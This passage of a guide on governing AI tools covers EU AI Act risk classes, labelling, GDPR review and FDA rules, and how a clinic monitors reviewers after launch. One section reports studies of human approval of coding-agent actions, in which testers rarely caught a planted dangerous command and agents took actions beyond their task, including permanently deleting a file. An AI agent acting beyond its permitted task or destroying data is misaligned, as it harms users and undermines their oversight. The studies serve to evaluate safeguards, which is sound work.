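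In this example, software that misfiles the employer's letter under "translations" may still be exempt, because classification depends on what the software is meant to do. An official who looks only at "supporting evidence" could then refuse the visa for lack of proof of work. If the software wrongly returns a complete form, the applicant could lose weeks. The Commission treats the task as procedural without considering how often either mistake happens.

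### Searching and drafting in the courts

The draft guidelines go into most detail about extraction and drafting in the part on the administration of justice. Annex III covers systems that help a court to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The Commission sorts court software roughly like this:

| What the software does for a court | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
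| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Not high-risk |
| Selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case | High-risk |
| Transcribes a hearing | Not high-risk |
| Summarises the key arguments from the transcript | May be high-risk |
| Extracts the names of parties, lawyers and witnesses for summonses | Not high-risk |
| Sorts incoming claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
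| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, even if staff review it later |
| Drafts decisions in small claims from templates | High-risk |

In most of these pairs, the software becomes high-risk when it starts to assess what the material means for the case. A keyword search returns the same judgments whoever the parties are, but software that picks precedents to match the facts has to select which facts matter. The Commission refuses to exempt drafts in small-claims cases, despite the small sums, because they are so close to the final decision.

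Writing new prose doesn't by itself make court software high-risk, though. The Commission would exempt a public case-law database that writes summaries of published decisions. Software that drafts a press release about a finished judgment falls outside the high-risk use, as does a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and required documents. None of these outputs influences how a judge decides a case. But if the chatbot gives the wrong deadline, someone could lose their chance to appeal, and nobody at the court would see the answer before it went out. The chatbot would rank with the automatic replier in the order of designs given at the start.

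The Commission accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect fundamental rights. Omitting a "not" from a witness's statement can do as much damage as a bad summary. The Commission still treats transcription as a technical task, so "not high-risk" means that the software has little influence on the decision when it works as intended.

Software for lawyers and their clients also falls outside this use, because lawyers and clients don't act for the court. This part of the Act therefore wouldn't have covered the tools that produced the invented cases in court filings.

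The EU classification doesn't consider whether a tool has been shown to help its users. The Default Assistant from Los Angeles would presumably be high-risk in the EU because it recommends an answer on each legal requirement, even though it made law students faster and more accurate. The untested version that shows only quotes might count as preparatory work.

Software can also review a person's work. The Commission would exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions that the draft doesn't address, as long as it doesn't suggest answers.

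### The clinic's router under the same test

Annex III includes emergency healthcare patient triage. It isn't clear whether this covers a clinic's ordinary inbox, where most messages are about repeat prescriptions.

A router that files messages by subject resembles the visa software and could be exempt. If it also moves a message up the queue because the patient wrote "dizzy", it is ranking by urgency, which is a judgement rather than a procedural task. This may also be profiling, since it evaluates a patient's health from personal data. But the clinic added the ranking for safety. Without it, the router would be easier to exempt but more dangerous, because it could send a dizzy patient's message to the prescription queue without checking whether it was urgent.

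The clinic should first ask its supplier whether the software is a medical device. In the EU, software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment often needs an outside assessment, and a drafting tool that advises a patient on her blood pressure tablets could well need one. It would then be high-risk as a product, and the four exemptions don't apply to products.

### Where review removes a duty: AI-generated text

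One rule in Article 50 of the same Act gives review much more weight. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the article, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission adopted the guidelines in July, and the EU's Official Journal published them on 12 November.

One part of Article 50 still depends on the task. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can read. The European Commission excludes systems for internal analysis that extract and structure data "but do not summarise it", along with outputs as short as single words and labels. The keyword router's output therefore needs no mark, but the drafting tool's replies probably need one, although a patient wouldn't see it.

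An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must say that AI generated it. It doesn't have to if a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), a law firm's reading of the guidelines, the reviewer must at least check the facts. Automated review, a cursory approval or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. If AI changes the substance of the text after a person has approved it, the exception no longer applies.

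A private reply to one patient isn't published text. But if the clinic used AI to write a web page on taking blood pressure tablets in hot weather, it would have to label the page or have someone check the medical facts and take responsibility for it. If an AI tool then shortened the approved page and dropped a warning, the clinic would need a new review or a label.

The clinic could also follow a voluntary code of practice from June 2026 that includes a commitment on human review of published text. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July, but that signing it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

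Jones Walker sees the exception as a sensible trade-off. A label shows readers how an organisation made a text, but not whether the text is true or who is responsible for it, and a responsible editor addresses both. How well this works depends on the quality of the fact-checking. A reader of an unlabelled page can't tell whether the reviewer caught nearly every error or only a third of them.

### Decisions about people: Article 22 of the GDPR

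Human involvement also matters under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. When an organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

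Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person really decides, whatever the software contributed. European data protection authorities therefore don't accept a token reviewer. In their guidelines on automated decisions, they expect the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

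The Court of Justice took this further in the 2023 SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and passed them to banks, which made the lending decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a visa official who always follows the software's ranking, or a clinic whose nurses never open a message in the prescription queue before its turn. Whether a delayed reply counts as a "similarly significant" effect would depend on how the delay affects the patient.

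Under EU law on consumer disputes, human review comes after the decision. According to the European Commission, 2025 amendments require bodies that settle these disputes out of court to tell the parties when they use automated means to reach a decision. The parties can then ask a person to review the outcome. These rules do not cover purely administrative tasks. Reviewing on request takes much less work than reviewing every case, but it only helps people who suspect an error and have the energy to object. It would not help the dizzy patient, who has no reason to question a friendly but wrong reply.

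### American rules on decision support

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the software can determine whether the software is a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, decision support software isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about a patient.
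4. The professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on this law in January 2026. The new version is more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

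The clinic's automatic replier would fail the test because it advises a patient. The drafting tool is more likely to pass if it shows the clinician the patient's message, her record and the source of any medical advice next to the draft. This layout also helps reviewers find errors.

However, the condition is only that a professional can check the recommendation, so a supplier could meet it with well-referenced drafts that busy clinicians approve without reading. The FDA recognised part of this problem in its 2022 guidance, which linked automation bias to time pressure and treated software for time-critical decisions as a device.

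### Transcribing, summarising and judging

NHS England, which runs the English health service, issued guidance in April 2025 on software that listens to consultations and writes notes. Software that only transcribes is probably not a medical device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation probably is, and would then need at least the lowest class of device registration. Clinicians have to review the notes in either case, so having a reviewer doesn't change how the software is classified.

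Drawing the line there makes sense because a summariser leaves out information, and a clinician who reads only the summary can't see what is missing. But a buyer might wrongly take "not a medical device" to mean "accurate". A transcript that turns "fifteen" into "fifty" may lead to the wrong dose even though nothing has been summarised.

The guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023 and revised in 2025, lists summarising large bodies of text, preparing presentations and writing emails as tasks where AI may be useful. It advises against using AI for legal analysis, or for research that turns up new information a judge can't verify independently. Judges remain personally responsible for anything issued in their name.

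Summarising therefore counts as one of the safer tasks for a judge, but brings extra duties for a supplier to the NHS. The difference makes some sense, because a judge can check a summary against the original document, whereas nobody remembers a consultation perfectly. Where the clinician has no transcript or recording, an AI summary of the conversation is much harder to review than a summary of a letter.

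### What the model developers require

The requirements in the developers' own terms depend on both the task and the reviewer. For example, OpenAI's rule on human review of high-stakes actions applies only in sensitive areas. The October 2025 version of its policy also banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved.

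Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar rule in its usage policy of September 2025. When an organisation uses Claude for advice or decisions that affect consumers in areas such as law, healthcare, insurance and finance, a qualified professional must review the output before it goes out. If consumers see the output directly, the organisation must also tell them that AI helped produce it. The requirements don't apply to dealings between businesses.

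Under both sets of terms, a receptionist could probably approve a draft about opening hours but not one about tablets. The choice of reviewer therefore affects whether the clinic complies with its contract, as well as detection rates. Terms are easier to change than laws, so the clinic should check the current version before each launch. A developer can cut off a customer that breaks its terms, but it can't easily tell whether a nurse or a receptionist approved a draft.

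### The case for each approach

Rules that depend on the task are more practical than rules that depend on human review. Before launch, a provider knows what its software is meant to do, but not how carefully other people will review the output. An authority can compare the provider's description with the product without watching anyone work. An organisation also can't avoid its duties just by having someone sign off on the output, which matters because reviewers miss many errors in tests.

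The task an application performs is only a rough guide to the harm it can cause. The Commission's test can exempt filing software that often loses documents, and it can burden a recommendation tool that makes people more accurate. It could also lead the clinic to use a router that ignores urgency.

The best argument for rules that depend on the reviewer is that they reflect how harm happens. A false sentence hurts nobody if a competent clinician deletes it, so it seems excessive to regulate her drafting tool as strictly as the automatic replier. Such rules also keep a person involved who can explain and correct the decision. This is probably the better approach for short texts on a subject the reviewer knows well.

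But authorities rarely see the review itself. They see a name, a time and perhaps the edits, which can all be there even if the reviewer only skimmed the text. Requirements for fact-checking, authority and access to the source make reviewers more likely to catch errors, but don't set a minimum share that they must catch.

The clinic therefore needs separate evidence for each kind of rule. For a task rule, it should keep the task description, the list of permissions and the supplier's classification. For a reviewer rule, it should keep the draft, the final text, the reviewer's qualifications and the results of its tests with planted errors. Even a 90 percent detection rate in those tests wouldn't support an exemption under Article 6(3). The clinic wouldn't necessarily break a reviewer rule if the rate were only 30 percent, but if it knew this and still published its health advice without a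 label, it would struggle to defend its fact-checking.

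## Step 7: Keep the scope from widening after launch

The clinic's test results, risk estimate and legal classification apply to the application as it worked when the clinic approved it. *Scope drift* happens when people gradually use an application for more than its assessment covered, often without anyone deciding to. For example, a receptionist deals first with the messages that have few keywords because they look quick, or a clinician who has found nothing wrong in 200 drafts stops opening the patient's record.

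### Five ways the scope widens

| What changes | Example in the clinic | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords become a ranking or a ground for decisions | Staff refuse phone appointments to patients whose keywords look minor | Staff act on messages that they haven't opened |
| Drafts go out unedited | Clinicians press "send" after a glance | More unchanged drafts, less time between opening and sending |
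| Volume outgrows the reviewers | Messages double and the clinic hires nobody | Drafts per reviewer per hour exceed the limit from the clinic's own test |
| A model update changes the errors | The supplier replaces the model overnight | A new version number, or new labels on old messages |
| An extractor becomes part of an agent that acts | A developer connects the router to the booking system | Another program reads the keywords |

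The first change is hard to see because the output stays the same. Microsoft suggests using its key phrase service for search indexes, or for word clouds of what hotel guests mention most. A missing phrase does little harm there. If staff use a keyword list to decide which patients to call today, a missing phrase can harm a patient. The clinic therefore has to track who reads the keywords and what they do next.

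Stored keywords can also last longer than the message they came from. In *AI in Clinical Practice*, a talk at an April 2026 workshop, emergency physician John Lee traces an error from an AI-written consultation note into the patient's problem list and a disease registry. The next AI summary may treat the error as confirmed history. If the clinic saved "warfarin" for the patient who had stopped taking it, a later reader would have no reason to doubt the entry.

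Even when the tool works well, reviewers can end up with more drafts than they can check properly, because it is tempting to fill the time saved with more work. At three minutes per draft, a clinician can review 20 an hour. If she gets 40, she has only 90 seconds for each, and the detection rate the clinic measured at the slower pace no longer applies.

A model update can make the old tests useless even if it reduces the number of errors. If the previous model mostly left out symptoms and the new one mostly misstates doses, clinicians will have learned to look for the wrong kind of error, and the clinic's planted errors will be out of date.

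### When an extractor becomes part of an agent

Suppose the router passes the keyword "dizzy" to a second model that estimates urgency, and a third program then books an appointment or puts the patient on a waiting list. The router hasn't changed. But a nurse who sees the keyword "inhaler" beside the patient's message can notice that the router missed a symptom, while a program that receives only the keyword can't.

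The European Commission addresses such combinations in paragraphs 75 and 76 of its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under paragraph 75, several AI systems count as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. If the combination serves a use listed in Annex III, the whole combination is high-risk. A component that would be exempt on its own loses its exemption if the system as a whole influences key aspects of the decision. The paragraph also covers agents that carry out a series of linked actions. It is meant to keep providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless.

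Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable from that system and its outputs don't structure or feed anything that materially influences the examination of an individual case. The visa filing software would keep its exemption if officials only opened the folders, but would lose it if a second program used the folder labels to score an applicant's credibility. Selling the two programs under separate names presumably wouldn't help, since the test also depends on where the output goes.

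A provider has to assess a system's intended use before putting it on the market or into service, so that assessment doesn't cover a connection a customer makes a year later. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the clinic's own developer makes such a change, the clinic could become responsible for the system's classification, even though the supplier had originally classified it correctly.

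### How often people approve an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which looks like human review of every step. The best figures on how people respond come from coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests.

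We can't learn much about users' attention from the 97 percent approval rate alone. If 3 percent of requests were dangerous, users would approve 97 percent whether they refused exactly those or refused 3 percent at random. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes, so they do push back on some questions. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they see a danger.

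Measuring attention requires planting a bad request. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click.

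Anthropic was using the test to argue for replacing these approvals with an automatic check, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own code. Both are reasons to treat 13.6 percent as a rough figure. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, about 5 percent, so having a person review only those 116 would probably have added very little.

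An approval rate can also hide large differences between kinds of request. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other 7 went beyond them. Participants who decided on every action allowed 94 percent of the required ones and 40 percent of the others, for an overall approval rate of about 73 percent. Some of the extra actions were acceptable, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which most participants allowed. But 12 of 34 also let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet.

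A second group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as deleting or spending, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules led to requests for actions beyond the task, the group approved 133 of 199. Yan recruited extra participants for this group only, and their own rules determined which requests they saw, so the comparison with the first group is imperfect. It still suggests that an "ask" rule mostly postpones the decision.

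*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. About half (47.7 percent) believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved by default. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

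Many tools offer to "always allow" an action, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such choices silently widen what the agent may do. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a permission request, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file incidents with agents. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those 105 the agent's actions had been approved automatically.

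People who approve everything may still be paying attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Similarly, a clinician might accept most drafts at a glance and stop at an occasional one. The clinic would need to test whether she stops at the right ones.

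### What to monitor

The clinic can calculate three rates from its ordinary records, for each category of message and each reviewer:

| Rate | Calculation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited acceptance | Drafts sent unchanged / drafts sent | It rises when drafts improve and when clinicians stop reading |
| Correction | Drafts with changed content / drafts reviewed | It doesn't count errors that clinicians leave in |
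| Complaint | Complaints and call-backs about errors / replies sent | Patients often can't tell that a reply is wrong |

The log must separate drafts that clinicians sent unchanged from drafts they ignored. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* couldn't make this distinction and had to exclude 138,196 notes without recorded edits. A measure of text overlap adds some detail. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, physicians who used more than a tenth of a draft kept 86 percent of it on average.

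No single rate of unedited acceptance is right for every clinic. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors edited only 34 of 144 AI-written answers, and one left an answer alone because it was "not completely wrong", which is a poor standard for advice on medicines. But in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), supervising physicians saw no clinically significant reason to edit the AI's message to the patient in 55 percent of simulated cases, so careful reviewers might send half of such messages unchanged. Bala (2026), in *Is AI turning you from physician to proofreader?*, warns that clinicians in a Californian pilot signed nearly 15 percent of AI notes without edits, but that rate doesn't seem obviously too high, since 94.7 percent of the notes had no serious error.

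Clinicians seem to prefer the better drafts. At Stanford, Chen and colleagues ran their automatic checker on drafts that clinicians had used and drafts they had discarded. It found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft. The 132 used drafts still contained 36 errors, so a clinician's choice to use a draft is weak evidence that it is correct.

A group average can hide a reviewer who has stopped reading the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited AI notes. Four left every section unchanged, which would barely change the group's average.

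Falling correction rates are just as ambiguous. In *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice*, physicians made slightly fewer revisions per document after they got an AI tool (1.26, down from 1.36), although the change didn't differ significantly from that in the control group. The paper interprets this as a sign that AI hadn't made review more of a burden, but less careful reading would produce the same figures. If clinicians correct fewer drafts but still catch as many of the clinic's planted errors, the drafts have probably improved.

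A possible routine is:

- Every week, someone calculates the three rates and the number of drafts per reviewer per hour, and checks the model's version.
- Every month, a clinician who didn't review them checks a random sample of sent replies and filed messages against their sources.
- Twice a year, and before any new model goes live, the clinic repeats its tests of the model and the reviewers.

For the model test, the clinic should keep a fixed set of messages with known answers and run it several times. Yan had a model label 20 software tools by what they do, ten times each. The 10 clear cases got the same labels every time, but 5 of the 10 difficult ones got different action labels from run to run. If the clinic ran its set only once before and once after an update, it could mistake this variation for a change in the model.

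The clinic should also decide in advance what triggers a new assessment. Sensible triggers include one serious error that reached a patient, a detection rate below the one in the risk estimate, a new model, a new group of users, and any program that starts to read the output. Each trigger needs a named person who can switch the function off. According to John Lee, monitoring after launch often consists of "dashboards no one has staff to act on".

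### How many outputs to check

If 1 percent of outputs are faulty, a randomly chosen output is sound with a probability of 0.99, and *n* outputs are all sound with a probability of 0.99ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fault, this must be no more than 5 percent:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07

So the clinic must check 299 outputs. For other error rates, the same formula gives:

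| Share of faulty outputs | Outputs to check |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that the checker recognises every fault. If she recognises only a third of them, as the physicians in the portal simulation did, she needs to check about 900 outputs instead of 299. She should therefore have the full record and more time than an ordinary reviewer. Even at three minutes each, 299 outputs take 15 hours.

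The clinic should also sample urgent messages separately. If 1 message in 50 is urgent, a random sample of 299 will contain about 6 urgent ones, far too few to show how the router handles them.

Noticing that the error rate has doubled is also much harder than seeing one fault. In a sample of 299, the clinic would expect 3 faults at an error rate of 1 percent and 6 at 2 percent. But about 8 percent of samples would contain 6 or more faults at the lower rate, and about 15 percent would contain 3 or fewer at the higher rate. Several months' results combined are more reliable than any single sample.

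### Widening the scope on purpose

Sometimes the clinic will want the software to do more. It can then add one function at a time and ask for evidence before each step. If it starts with the keyword router, the steps might be:

| New function | Evidence required first |
|---|---|
| Write drafts that nobody sees | A new list of harms, and a check of the law and the developer's terms |
| Show staff drafts about opening hours | 299 hidden drafts on this subject without a serious fault |
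| Show clinicians drafts about medicines | The same for medicines, a planted-error test, and a lower estimated risk than for replies written without AI |
| Send replies about opening hours without review | An error rate that is acceptable before review, and a tested way to correct a wrong reply |

Hidden drafts let the clinic count the model's errors without exposing patients to them, because clinicians still write every reply. Each new function should have an end date, after which it stops unless someone renews it based on current figures. The table deliberately has no step for sending advice about medicines without review. Tim Burdick, a family physician who worked on the Dartmouth study of drafts, expects models to improve but doesn't foresee a time when the portal can send replies without a clinician editing them first.

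Anthropic expanded the use of its automatic check for Claude Code in stages. At first, users could turn it on themselves. After outside attacks and the test with paid testers, Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, while large business customers still had to choose it. The software returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps. However, the published data come only from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works for someone who uses an app to manage email.

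### Better models and less careful reviewers

The argument for relaxing limits is that they take up the same amount of staff time but prevent fewer errors as the tool improves. A nurse who writes every reply spends as much time on it whether the drafting tool would have been wrong in 5 percent of cases or in 0.1 percent. People also get around limits that annoy them, so a looser limit that staff follow may be safer than a strict one they bypass. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster", and he sometimes bypassed the requests.

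However, reviewers check less as the model improves, so as many errors can get through as with the old model. The good record cited to justify a wider scope also comes from the narrow task, and filing 10,000 messages correctly is no evidence that a router can advise on tablets.

Both arguments seem right, so the clinic should base any decision to widen the scope on errors counted before review. If it counts only the errors that reach patients, it is relying on reviewers whose attention may decline after the change. It should start by relaxing the limits that take the most time and prevent the least harm, such as the review of replies about opening hours. Denying the router permission to send has almost no downside, so there is no reason to remove that limit.

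For advice about medicines, collecting the evidence may take longer than the model stays in use. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious fault, the clinic needs 2,995 drafts without one. At 2,000 messages about medicines a year, that takes a year and a half, and the count starts again whenever the supplier replaces the model.
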